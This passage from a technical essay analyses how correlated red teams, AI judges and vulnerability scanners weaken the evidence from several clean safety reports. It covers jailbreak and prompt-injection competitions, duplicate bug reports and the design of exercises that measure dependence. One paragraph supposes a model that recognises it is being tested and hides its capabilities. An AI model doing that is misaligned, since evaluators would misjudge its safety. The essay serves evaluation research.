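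Measurements of ρ for red teams are hard to find, but several studies have measured it for AI judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven model families classify the logical relation between pairs of sentences, and scored their answers against the majority answer of 100 human annotators. Across 1,000 items, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges counted as about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item.

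Two other studies found similar values. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judges to check product labels. Correlations between judges averaged 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, and the panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. In *RoPoLL* (2026), the average correlation among 13 judges was 0.49 on two data sets and 0.71 on a third, which implies ceilings of about 2.0 and 1.4 independent judges, respectively.

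Kohli's conclusion that no panel of current models can exceed about 2.6 effective judges is too strong. The ceiling of 1/ρ applies only if new judges are as correlated with the panel as its present members are with each other. Correlations between pairs of Kohli's judges ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, so choosing less correlated judges could raise the ceiling. Choosing less correlated red teams could likewise raise the ceiling on the effective number of teams.

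Kohli also checked whether the correlations came from some items being harder than others. Shuffling each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty left an average correlation of only 0.06. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed, and an item that is easy for people may be hard for every language model. The test therefore rules out difficulty for people as the main explanation, but leaves open whether the models' training makes the same items hard for them.

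### Finding which teams depend on each other

We also can't tell from the five-team counts *which* teams overlap. Shared successes add up to 110 across the ten pairs of teams, an average of 11 per pair. The table gives two ways to assign the successes to teams, both keeping every count in the first table and each team's total of 20.

| Arrangement (invented) | Pairs of teams | Shared successes per pair | Correlation | BF10 per pair |
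|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | all ten | 11 | 0.44 | 790 |
| Two toolkits | pairs among teams 1, 2 and 3 | 18 | 0.88 | 5 × 10¹³ |
| Two toolkits | teams 4 and 5 | 14 | 0.63 | 2.7 million |
| Two toolkits | pairs with one team from each group | 7 | 0.19 | 1.3 |

Both arrangements have an average correlation of 0.44, so the effective number of teams is 1.8 in each. But in the even arrangement the dependence is spread over all the teams, while in the other it is mostly within two groups, as you might expect if teams 1, 2 and 3 used one attack toolkit and teams 4 and 5 used another. The Bayes factors come from the flat-prior formula for two teams. They help show where the overlap is, but we can't multiply them together because the ten pairs reuse the same results.

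A better approach is to fit one model to the whole grid of attacks and teams:

log odds of success = overall level + team effect + attack effect + toolkit-by-attack effect

The team effect accounts for skill, and the attack effect for difficulty that all the teams share. The toolkit-by-attack effect raises or lowers the chance of success on an attack for every team with the same toolkit, so it captures agreement within a toolkit beyond the agreement among all teams. Comparing the model with and without this effect gives a Bayes factor for dependence within toolkits. When the effect is included, teams are exchangeable within a toolkit but not between toolkits, a form of partial exchangeability. Vieira and colleagues' method suits models like this because it needs only one fit, whereas testing every combination of P kinds of effect by comparing separate models would take 2ᴾ fits.

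If nobody recorded the toolkits, the analyst can use pairwise terms, as in the log-linear models for free search. A shared test set makes this easier because it includes the attacks that failed for everyone. But five teams can produce 32 patterns of success and failure, and most would contain few or none of the 100 attacks, so the ten pairwise terms would be hard to estimate well. Recording the toolkits beforehand takes much less work than trying to infer them.

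A large toolkit-by-attack effect still wouldn't prove that the toolkit caused the agreement, because teams that choose the same software may also have similar training. If all five teams use the same toolkit, its effect again looks like ordinary difficulty.

*BFpack* can also test whether the correlation is stronger in some categories than in others. Its example tests whether pupils resemble their schoolmates more in private schools than in public ones. For red teams, an analyst could test whether teams agree more about role-play attacks than about disguised-text attacks. The 2019 version required groups of equal size, so every attack would need results from the same number of teams.

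### Attacks that resemble each other

Every calculation so far has treated the 100 attacks as separate pieces of evidence. If many of them are rewordings of each other, the Bayes factor is too large. Suppose the 100 invented attacks were 20 attacks, each in five nearly identical versions, and each team got the same result on all five versions of an attack. The proportions in the table would be the same, but with 20 separate attacks the Bayes factor would fall from about 10²¹ to roughly 10,000.

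*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) presents a Bayesian model for this problem. It represents each prompt as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and groups prompts whose numbers are similar. In the model, all prompts in a group have the same success rate. The number of groups is unknown, so the model averages over possible groupings, giving more weight to those that predict the results well.

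The test covered four sets of attack prompts and two small language models, with each prompt run 25 times. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. In one set, designed to make the models produce raw control codes for a computer terminal, the two models' success rates were 31% and 21% before similar prompts were grouped, and about 25% and 24% afterward. The original gap came mostly from differences in the sizes of these groups.

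When Llewellyn and colleagues used hand-labelled groups, the rates for the same set were 20% and 23%, which reverses the order of the two models. The choice of groups matters here, as it does when matching reports. For a list of jailbreaks, grouping by suspected weakness may work better than grouping by text.

### Five clean reports

Suppose five teams each look for a particular kind of failure, such as a universal jailbreak, and none finds it. Assume each team has a 60% chance of finding such a failure if it exists, and never confirms one that doesn't exist.

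If the failure doesn't exist, a clean report is certain. If it does exist, a clean report from one team has probability 0.4. One clean report therefore favours absence by 1 / 0.4, or 2.5 to 1. If the teams are independent given that the failure exists, five clean reports have probability 0.4⁵ = 0.01024, so together they favour absence by about 98 to 1.

With ρ = 0.44, the beta-binomial probability that all five miss the failure is

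0.4 × 0.664 × 0.767 × 0.821 × 0.855 = 0.143

Each number after the first is the chance that the next team misses the failure given that all the earlier teams missed it. This chance rises because every miss makes it more likely that the failure is hard for every team to find. Five clean reports now favour absence by 1 / 0.143, or about 7 to 1.

| Clean reports (invented) | Odds for absence, independent teams | Odds for absence, ρ = 0.44 |
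|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 6.3 to 1 | 3.8 to 1 |
| 5 | 98 to 1 | 7 to 1 |
| 10 | 9,537 to 1 | 12 to 1 |
| 20 | 91 million to 1 | 19 to 1 |

The difference can change a decision. Someone who starts 90% sure that a failure exists would be 8% sure after five independent clean reports, but still 56% sure after five correlated ones. A high starting probability is reasonable for some kinds of failure. Every system tested for UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had some vulnerability, but that doesn't make a universal jailbreak equally likely.

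The 7 to 1 ratio also depends on the beta-binomial model's assumption that almost no failure is impossible to find, which means more clean reports always help. The value of ρ doesn't tell us whether that assumption is right. Suppose instead that all five teams are blind to 23% of failures, and each team finds the remaining failures 78% of the time. The average detection rate is still 60% and ρ is still 0.44, but five clean reports favour absence by only 4.4 to 1. Twenty clean reports would do no better if the extra teams had the same blind spots.

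At the other extreme, some failures could be so easy that every team finds them, while the rest are all equally hard to find. With the same average and the same ρ, five clean reports are then worth about 13 to 1. So for this average and ρ, five clean reports can be worth anything from 4.4 to 1 up to 13 to 1, depending on how detection rates vary across failures. The low end seems more relevant to safety, since blind spots are the main reason to hire several teams.

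Knowing which teams depend on each other also helps. Suppose teams 1, 2 and 3 always find or miss the same failures, teams 4 and 5 do too, and the two groups are independent. The five clean reports then count as two independent ones, which gives odds of 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25 to 1. A sixth clean report from a team with either group's toolkit would add nothing, but one from an equally good team with an independent approach would raise the odds to about 16 to 1.

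It's also a large assumption that ρ is the same for clean reports as for the test set. The 100 attacks probably included some that didn't work, so the teams' correlation on real failures could be lower. But organisers can only list attacks that somebody has thought of, so the test set may understate how often all the teams miss something new.

### What a team must know about its own methods

The 60% detection rate does most of the work in these calculations, and real reports rarely include one. Kaur shows how much depends on it. Let q₁ be the probability that a red-team campaign produces a harmful result if the model has elevated risk, and q₀ the probability if the risk is acceptable. After n independent clean campaigns, the likelihood ratio for elevated risk is

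[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

The calculation for five clean reports uses q₁ = 0.6 and q₀ = 0. If each team had a 10% chance of reporting a failure that wasn't there, the evidence from five independent clean reports would be (0.9 / 0.4)⁵, or about 58 to 1, instead of 98 to 1.

The gap between q₁ and q₀ matters more than a high success rate. In Kaur's earlier example, with rates of 90% and 10%, a single clean campaign gave a Bayes factor of 9 to 1. With rates of 90% and 85%, five independent clean campaigns together give only about 7.6 to 1, because the procedure succeeds almost as often against one kind of model as against the other. These rates are illustrative, not measurements of any real team.

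The same formula applies to a fixed list of prompts, where each prompt is a trial. Suppose a risky model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and an acceptable model gives them to 0.5%. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the result favours the acceptable model by about 14 to 1. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result favours it by 1.3 to 1. For the rarest harms, a bigger list soon becomes impractical. Kaur calculates that reaching 10 to 1 takes 458 prompts at a harm rate of 1%, but 46,049 at a rate of 0.01%.

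An adaptive campaign, by contrast, is only one trial under Kaur's rule, because a tester who starts with a bad idea may spend the next 99 prompts on it. In the invented example, a clean campaign with a 60% detection rate has a Bayes factor of 2.5 to 1 whether it took 100 prompts or 1,000, as long as the extra prompts didn't raise that rate. Similarly, 100 prompts with a correlation of 0.5 count as only about 2 under the formula for the effective number.

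Prompts on a fixed list can be correlated too, if they come from the same template. With 10 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 520 prompts count as about 274 independent ones. Kaur warns that putting this smaller number into the formula for independent trials is only an approximation, and recommends the beta-binomial model instead. For example, treating the five clean reports as 1.8 independent reports gives 5.3 to 1, while the beta-binomial model gives 7 to 1.

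Kaur proposes measuring q₁ with a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. If a team finds the problem in 6 of 10 independent campaigns against the reference model, a rough estimate of its detection rate is 60%, though with only 10 campaigns the true rate could easily be 35% or 80%. Running all five teams against several such models would also help estimate ρ.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions, which provides something close to a positive control. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack, with no universal jailbreak found below an estimated cost of $14,000, while attacks succeeded against both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These successes show that the attacks can work, which makes the clean results more informative than they would be alone. But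 a team's detection rate against weakly defended models is weak evidence of its rate against a jailbreak that is much harder to find. Detection rates can also go out of date quickly, since UK AISI reports a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart.

A positive control can also mislead if the target model, unlike the reference model, recognises that it is being tested and hides what it can do. In that case q₁ will be too high for the target, and the clean report will look like stronger evidence than it is. Kaur considers q₀ even harder to estimate, because it requires a model that is known to be acceptable. An upper limit on q₀ is enough for a cautious calculation, since a higher q₀ makes a clean result weaker evidence.

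Kaur doesn't work out how to combine different kinds of evidence, and the formula for n campaigns assumes that the campaigns are independent, so it can't replace an estimate of how strongly several teams' misses are correlated. Kaur does ask developers to report the correlation within an evaluation and the unit they are counting. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 shows why the unit matters. It reported 4 problem cases among 328 prompts, but the company had sampled five responses to each prompt, so a reader can't calculate what share of the 1,640 responses were harmful. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures by AI developers, Kaur found only one result with an exact numerator and denominator for a harm rate, and none with the information about dependence needed to interpret it.

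## What teams share and how much their findings overlap

The strength of the evidence from several clean reports depends on how strongly the teams' misses are correlated, which depends partly on what the teams share. Two teams may run the same attack software, start from the same public prompts, expect the same attacks to work, hire the same contractor or read each other's reports. Each kind of sharing should produce a different pattern in the results, though differences in difficulty between attacks can produce several of the same patterns.

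### Attack software and attacker models

Two teams that run the same attack program should succeed and fail on many of the same requests, because the program works better on some requests than on others. Their results should agree with each other more than either team's agree with those of a team that uses different software. The agreement won't be perfect, because the outputs of both the program and its target are partly random.

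Teams that write their own software can still use the same AI model to compose their attacks. This would leave a fainter pattern, mostly similar wording and similar omissions. Using models from different companies may not remove this pattern, since Kim and colleagues found that such models often make the same mistakes.

For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI used one automated toolkit to send several hundred thousand prompts to four developers' models. This is a sensible way to compare models, but if each developer cited its own result as outside evidence of safety, the four results would share any blind spot in the toolkit.

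### Public prompts

If teams copy from a public collection, their prompts should contain matching text, perhaps down to the same spelling mistakes. The overlap would be large even if an analyst counted only exact matches, and it should disappear for weaknesses that nobody had written about when the teams did their work. This applies mainly when teams search freely. On a shared test set, every team tries the same listed prompts, so copying would show only in how the teams adapt them.

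Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) report in *Security Stress Test* that FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model. The jailbreak worked unchanged, with a 100% success rate, and took about 15 minutes of effort. Any other team that tried the same post would probably have reported the same jailbreak without contacting FAR.AI.

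Test sets can also combine sources that look separate. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses a set of 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bug bounty, expert red teams at the UK and US government institutes, and academic papers. If a new team uses this set and its results agree with the institutes' reports, some of that agreement comes from the institutes' own jailbreaks being in the set.

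Public releases can also make teams fail together. After a competition on Gray Swan's platform, the organisers published 95 attacks that had worked on Alibaba's open model Qwen but on none of the closed models. Two teams that tried only those attacks on a closed model would probably both find nothing, and the second clean report would add almost no evidence to the first.

### Training and expectations

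Teams with similar training should agree more about techniques than about wording. In the earlier invented lists of six reports each, the overlap was 9% by exact prompt and 43% by technique, and real lists from such teams should show a similar gap. These teams would also miss the same things, but only a third team that looks elsewhere could reveal this.

In the jailbreak challenge analysed in *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), 36 participants used the same family of techniques on its own, more than used any other family. It was also the only family that succeeded at least once on each of the nine tasks. The counts don't show whether participants chose it because they had all learned it in the same places or because they tried several things and this one worked.

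*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants in the Gray Swan competition tried to mislead AI agents by hiding instructions in material the agents would read, such as emails. They made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The researchers then searched for groups of nearly identical attacks that had worked in at least three scenarios, and found five.

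One person wrote all 63 attacks in the largest group. Three other groups also had a single author each, so four people wrote 98 attacks between them. The remaining group's 19 attacks came from nine people. Near-copies therefore came mostly from individuals reusing their own templates. This suggests that participants copied each other less than one might fear, but it also means that 63 successes can be closer to one discovery than to 63 separate ones.

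Dziemian and colleagues caution that participants may have converged because they already knew the same techniques. Their search looked for similar text, so it could miss cases where two people expressed the same idea in different words.

### Contractors who work for several developers

A contractor can contribute to several developers' reports, so evidence that seems to come from several companies may come from one group of testers. If so, two reports should agree more when the same contractor worked on both than when different contractors did, even if the developers had no contact.

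Gray Swan's *Latest News* (2026) lists Anthropic and OpenAI among the users of its platform. Gray Swan says in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests, that its public competitions "source the attacks we test with". By December 2026 the company had run 19 competitions, covering 147 models, and published reports on 78 model releases. It keeps its test items private so that developers don't train on them, which also makes the items harder for outsiders to copy.

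Organisations still share attacks with each other. Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks from their competition and reran them on all 13 models and two others. They gave each developer the attack data for its own models and for open models, and gave the full data to the UK's AI Security Institute and to CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI. CAISI writes in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that it will be able to use the data to improve its own security measurements.

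So an attack by one participant could end up in Gray Swan's benchmark, a developer's internal tests and two governments' tests. If all four reported it, a reader could mistake one discovery for four. These sources describe how an attack could be shared this way, but not how often that has happened.

Shared attacks can produce shared successes or shared failures, depending on which model they had already beaten. The 44 selected attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the competition, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the selected attacks that had beaten Qwen worked on Opus 4.5. Teams that reuse attacks that beat weak models may therefore agree that a strong model is safe.

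### Published reports

If team B learns from team A's report, B's findings should start to resemble A's only after A publishes, and A's earlier findings should show no influence from B. A patch can hide this pattern, because A's jailbreaks may no longer work by the time B tries them.

Something similar happened on a small scale in the competition, where the running total of successes against two of the models began rising much faster when participants discovered templates that worked widely. But participants could see what worked on one model and try it on another, so this could have happened without anyone learning from someone else. To tell whether they had, an analyst would need to know what each participant had read.

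### The closest measurements on AI models

No published study appears to measure how much separate red teams' jailbreaks overlap on the same model, or to compute a Bayes factor for that overlap. The capture-recapture work that Theodoro cites doesn't cover red teams either. The competition data could probably support such a study, since most of the models had 130 to 160 attackers each.

Chang and colleagues measured overlap between target models rather than between attackers. Of their 3,212 prompts, 151 worked at least 90% of the time on every model in one comparison, and 215 worked at most 10% of the time on every model. Two teams with no contact would therefore agree about at least a tenth of the prompts, whichever of these models they attacked.

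The closest measurement comes from research on defences. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, studied whether different safeguards fail on the same harmful requests. As a baseline, they ran the same automated attack three times on Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023, with no added safeguards. The attack tried to get the model to comply with 100 harmful requests.

Success on individual requests had a correlation of 0.620 between two runs. The attack succeeded on about 74% of requests, so out of 100 requests, both runs would succeed on roughly 67, compared with 55 if their successes were independent. Each run would succeed on about 7 requests where the other failed, and both would fail on about 19. For these counts, the flat-prior formula gives a Bayes factor of about 34 million in favor of dependence.

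This is roughly what an analyst might see if two red teams used identical software and never spoke. The evidence of dependence would be overwhelming, yet the teams would still disagree on about 14 of the 100 requests. The two teams in the running invented example have a correlation of 0.5, so shared software could explain their overlap. The comparison is rough because the success rates are very different.

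Some of the agreement between runs must come from requests that are easy or hard for any attacker. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked each safeguard separately and found that no two safeguards agreed clearly more than two runs with no safeguard did. When they adjusted for how hard it was to get each request past the unprotected model, 71% of the association between safeguards disappeared. That figure excludes pairs that included one safeguard, a separate AI model that screens prompts and answers. On a better-protected model, difficulty explained about half as much.

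This measure of difficulty comes from attacks on the unprotected model, so the attack software's own limits could again be mistaken for difficulty. The measure therefore doesn't establish that most of the overlap between red teams would also come from difficulty.

### Duplicate reports in software security

Software security has much more evidence than jailbreak research about separate people finding the same thing. Software flaws are also easier to match than jailbreaks, because two reports can point to the same lines of code.

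Older estimates varied widely. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) studied more than 4,300 flaws, including many in web browsers and Android, and estimated that 15% to 20% had at least two independent discoverers within a year. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied a private collection of more than 200 working attacks on flaws the software's makers didn't know about, and estimated that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of such flaws in a year.

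The two estimates differ partly because they count different events. A public bug tracker can record a duplicate whenever two people report the same flaw. For a secret exploit, Ablon and Bogart could count a rediscovery only if someone disclosed the flaw publicly, so they would miss another group that found it and kept it secret. Many people also search for flaws in popular browsers, while the owners of a private collection have reason to keep flaws that others are unlikely to find. Estimates for jailbreaks would probably differ in the same way between a busy public bounty and a contractor's confidential tests.

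In 2026, maintainers of widely used software began to describe far more duplication. Tarreau (2026), a developer who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, wrote that duplicate reports had never happened before and now arrived daily from people using the same or slightly different tools. Kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman adds in the post *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Greg KH, 2026) that different groups were reporting the same issue within the few days it takes to merge a fix.

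He was replying to Clemens Lang of Red Hat, a Linux distributor. Lang had seen several independent groups using language models report the same issue during the embargo period, when a flaw is kept secret until a fix is ready. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bagnall (2026) estimates that "maybe a third" of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, are reported more than once. This is an impression, not a count, and it has no time limit, so it isn't directly comparable with the 2017 rates.

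Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux kernel project, blames AI tools for duplicate bug reports. In Security Boulevard's *Torvalds Offers Guidance as AI Bug Reports Clog Up Linux Security Workflow*, he warns that if you found a bug with AI tools, "the chances are somebody else found it too." Under the kernel's current guidance, contributors should generally treat bugs found with AI as public. This is reasonable advice for people who handle reports, but the duplicates are weaker evidence that similar tools caused the overlap.

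The number of reports also rose, by Tarreau's estimate from about 10 a week over the previous year to 5 to 10 a day since the start of 2026. More reports bring more duplicates even if everyone searches independently, because the number of pairs that could match grows much faster than the number of reports. Ten reports make 45 pairs, and 50 make 1,225.

Suppose any two reports in the same week have a 1 in 175 chance of describing the same bug. Fifty reports would then produce about seven matching pairs a week, or one a day. Ten reports would produce about one a month. So volume alone could explain much of the change, particularly since Tarreau attributes the previous year's growth to worthless AI-written reports.

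But volume doesn't explain why the chance of a match would be as high as 1 in 175. We would expect that chance if people drew at random from only 175 equally findable bugs. If the kernel has many more bugs than that, the reports must be concentrated on a small share of them. This could happen because people use similar tools, or because some bugs are easy to find with any good tool.

### Repeated scans of the same code

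Controlled experiments can at least set who searches and where. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) compared 24 configurations, each pairing a language model with a runner, the software that lets the model work as an agent. Each configuration searched the same production code twice for flaws that were not yet public. The researchers matched reports by root cause, had other models review them and reproduced the flaws before counting them.

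Together the 48 runs found 265 distinct security flaws. The best configuration found 160 of them, or 60.4%, in its two runs. Two runs of the same configuration often found different flaws. Their Jaccard overlap (flaws found by both runs divided by flaws found by either) was between 0.41 and 0.62 for 22 of the 24 configurations. The other two configurations, which found very few flaws, had overlaps of 0.35 and 0.83.

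These results provide an unusually clear check on the Lincoln-Petersen estimate.

| Configuration's model | Flaws in run 1 | Flaws in run 2 | Found in both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 127 | 115 | 82 | 178 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 105 | 106 | 81 | 137 |
| Opus 5 | 67 | 86 | 48 | 120 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 19 | 23 | 19 | 23 |

The true total is at least 265, so every estimate is too low. The estimate from Gemma, a small model that kept finding nearly the same flaws, is too low by a factor of more than 11. A team that reruns its own search and sees mostly familiar results may have exhausted only the flaws it is able to find.

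We can also calculate an odds ratio for the two GLM-5.3 runs, because the other runs show that both missed at least 105 flaws. The ratio is 82 × 105 / (45 × 33), or about 5.8, and any flaws that no run found would make it higher. This dependence is unsurprising, since both runs used the same model and tools. But the two lists can still look quite different to a reader, because they overlap by only about half.

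Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026), in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, found more stability across repeated scans. All five authors work at the security company Snyk, whose scanner produced the reference list of flaws, so the study is better evidence about repeatability than about which tool is best. Five configurations of Claude models each scanned ten small JavaScript projects five times. In 134 of the 158 cases where a configuration found a flaw on Snyk's list, it found that flaw in all five scans. Of the 161 distinct reports that matched nothing on the list, 80 appeared in only one of the five scans.

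If most of the extra reports were mistakes, this would fit Bagnall's remark that the invalid reports to Samba are all invalid in their own ways, and agreement between teams would be a useful sign that a finding is real. But on one project, all 25 scans wrongly reported that a database could be attacked through a function that only printed text. On another, all 25 reported a database flaw that was probably real and that Snyk's scanner had missed. Red teams that share a faulty judge can also agree on a false finding.

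A clean scan can be unreliable as well. In *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection*, 50 models each looked for 50 known flaws ten times. In a single pass, the strongest model would be expected to find only 26.7 of them. The researchers had chosen flaws that models find on some runs and miss on others, so typical flaws would give more consistent results. Even so, repeated runs weren't independent. They succeeded or failed together more often than a binomial model predicts.

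### What diversity adds

Different searchers find different things. Of the 265 flaws in Galea Curmi and Wilde's study, 38 (14.3%) were each found by only one model, and leaving out any of several models would have missed some flaws. They conclude that complete coverage requires a combination of models.

Attack methods also differ. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, one safeguard let through only 3% of attacks from their main method but 19% from a second method, in which an AI model rewrites its own prompts. This was even though the second method had about a thirtieth of the search budget. A red team that used only the main method would have greatly overestimated this safeguard.

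*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) compared using different models with running the same model repeatedly. It tested ten fairly cheap models on 95 real flaws originally discovered by an AI system from AISLE, the researchers' own company. Four scans by the strongest model found 65 of the flaws, while one scan from each of the four leading models found 68 on average. Twelve scans split among three inexpensive models found 70, for about half the cost of the strongest model's four scans.

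So using different models helped, but less than it would have if their findings had been independent. A single scan found on average 68% of what the same model found in four, which implies that the leading models each found about 40 to 45 flaws per scan. Four independent scans at those rates would find about 85 of the 95 flaws. By this rough calculation, four scans by one model found 20 fewer flaws than four independent scans would, and using four different models reduced that shortfall by only 3.

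The dependence is clearer at the extremes. The last column of this table shows what would be expected if every model or configuration had found flaws at its actual overall rate, but independently of the others.

| Result | Observed | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Simecek and colleagues: all ten models found it | 21 of 95 | 0.2 |
| Simecek and colleagues: no model found it | 11 of 95 | 0.03 |
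| Galea Curmi and Wilde: only one model found it | 38 of 265 | 0.1 |

On average, more than eight of the 24 configurations found each flaw. If they had found flaws independently and all flaws had been equally easy to find, almost every flaw would have had several finders. The 38 unique findings in the bottom row therefore suggest that flaws differ greatly in difficulty, that the models have different specialities, or both. So red teams whose reports each contain a few unique jailbreaks aren't necessarily independent.

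In other tasks, diversity may add very little. In *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025), 14 models tried to repair 56 software flaws, and one model succeeded where all the others failed in only two cases. The researchers conclude that most of the benefit would come from picking the best model. But searching for jailbreaks seems closer to finding unknown flaws than to repairing known ones.

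### Shared tools or common difficulty

None of the software studies can separate the effect of shared tools from that of common difficulty. The kernel maintainers have no systematic record of which tool produced which report. Galea Curmi and Wilde's configurations all started from files chosen by the same filter and used the same basic instructions. The models also ran on different runners, so a difference between two configurations could come from the model or the runner.

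Simecek and colleagues used the same scanning software for all ten models and told each model which files to examine. How hard a flaw was to find depended heavily on its programming language. Of the 21 flaws that every model found, 18 were in JavaScript or PHP, and 9 of the 11 that no model found were in C. The flaws in C seem harder to find, but that may be because the shared software is worse at handling C.

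Language doesn't explain all of the agreement, either. The typical model found 31% of the 45 flaws in C. Ten independent models with that success rate would all miss about one of them, but these models all missed nine. Those nine may be unusually hard for anyone to find, or the shared software may have kept all ten models from finding them. To find out, someone would have to run the same models with different software on the same flaws.

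## Designing exercises that can measure dependence

To separate the effects of shared tools from those of common difficulty, organisers need to assign tools to teams and have every team attack the same targets. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *GreyZone*, did the second of these, running four automated red-teaming services on the same 46 scenarios in ten applications built around AI agents. They reset the applications between runs and used a separate program to check whether each attack had worked.

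The services' success rates were between 21% and 25%, and together they succeeded on 18 of the 46 scenarios. Four independent services with those rates would have succeeded on about 30, even with one try each. The services' successes therefore overlapped heavily, although each service used its own methods. The overlap could have arisen because those methods were alike or because the other 28 scenarios were hard, and the totals don't distinguish between these explanations.

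### Running the exercise

An exercise that could tell these explanations apart might run as follows:

1. Freeze the model, its safeguards and its settings, and give each team its own copy.
2. Record what each team has already read and which prompts it already has, then stop the teams from communicating.
3. Assign each team a toolkit and a prompt collection at random. Have every team try the same 100 attacks in a random order, with the same number of tries on each.
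4. Follow this with free search, first with the assigned tools and then with any tools the team likes.
5. Log every attempt, including the failures, and score them all under one rule.

The frozen copy can be separate from the public version, so if a team finds something dangerous, the developer can patch the public version at once without changing the copy.

The listed attacks should be tasks, such as particular harmful requests, rather than finished prompts. If the prompts were already written, the assigned prompt collections could have no effect.

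*StealthCup* (2025), a security exercise on simulated networks, shows how to keep teams apart. Each team attacked its own copy of the network, and every reset changed the passwords but kept the possible attack paths the same. Organisers of a jailbreak exercise could also put a distinctive, harmless phrase in each team's prompt collection. If the phrase turns up in another team's log, the two teams have probably been in contact.

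Teams also need equal instructions and budgets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a team's instructions and the number of attack rounds can both change what it finds. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which seven automated systems searched the same software for flaws. Each team had $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of language model credit. Three unscored practice rounds let organisers and teams fix problems beforehand.

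The log needs a separate code for attempts that nobody could score. *Agentic Security* (2026) found that most attack software records these as failed attacks, even when the cause was a technical error. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), the software didn't retry when Anthropic's servers were overloaded, which lowered Claude's apparent completion rate. Two teams working through the same outage would record the same false failures and look dependent.

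### Assigning toolkits and prompts at random

Suppose eight teams draw lots for two toolkits and two prompt collections, so that two teams get each of the four combinations. The teams make 28 pairs. Suppose also that every team succeeds on 20 of the 100 attacks.

| What the pair shares | Number of pairs | Shared successes per pair (invented) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8 | 7 | 2.8 |
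| Prompt collection only | 8 | 8 | 3.8 |
| Toolkit only | 8 | 10 | 7.0 |
| Both | 4 | 12 | 13.5 |

Attacks that are easy for everyone raise the odds ratio in all four rows. The odds ratio for pairs that share neither a toolkit nor prompts measures the combined effect of these attacks and anything else all the teams have in common, such as similar training. Dividing the "toolkit only" odds ratio by the "neither" odds ratio gives the effect of sharing a toolkit, 7.0 / 2.8 = 2.5. The same calculation for prompts gives about 1.4.

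Pairs that share both a toolkit and a collection have an odds ratio of 13.5. If the two effects multiplied, it would be 7.0 × 3.8 / 2.8 = 9.5. The observed ratio is higher perhaps because one toolkit works especially well with one of the collections.

Assigning toolkits by lot matters because teams that choose the same toolkit may also think alike. The 28 pairs are still not separate pieces of evidence, since each team appears in seven of them. An analyst can allow for this by keeping the results fixed, reshuffling which team had which tools, and counting how often reshuffling produces an effect at least as large as the observed one.

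This layout needs at least four teams, one for each combination, but four are too few to be convincing. There are only six distinct ways to label their pairs, so even the clearest possible toolkit effect would appear by luck one time in six. With eight teams there are 630 ways. If organisers can't find eight teams, each team could use one toolkit on a random half of the attacks and the other on the rest. Every pair would then share a toolkit on about 50 attacks, although teams might carry tricks from one toolkit to the other.

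Some evidence already suggests that tools change which failures a searcher finds. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted hidden behaviours in 56 models and had an AI investigator look for them. With transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool, the investigator identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. But it identified a behaviour concerning animal welfare in only 37 runs with the transcripts, compared with 60 without. Its overall success rates were fairly close, at 31% with the transcripts and 36% without.

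A toolkit's effect can also depend on who uses it. When Galea Curmi and Wilde gave four models a better prompt and a map of the code, the severity-weighted yield of security flaws rose by 86% for the weakest model and by 2% for the strongest. A toolkit effect measured on weak teams may therefore not apply to expert ones.

### Planting failures

Organisers can't count the failures that every team misses in a free search, but they can plant failures in the test model and count how many of those no team finds. They might train the model to comply with prompts that use a certain technique, or switch off a classifier for one language.

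Software engineers estimate how many faults remain by planting known ones, a method called error seeding that works even with a single team. In an exercise from the lecture notes *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, testers find 73 of 100 planted faults and 219 real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, there were about 219 / 0.73 = 300 real faults, and about 81 remain.

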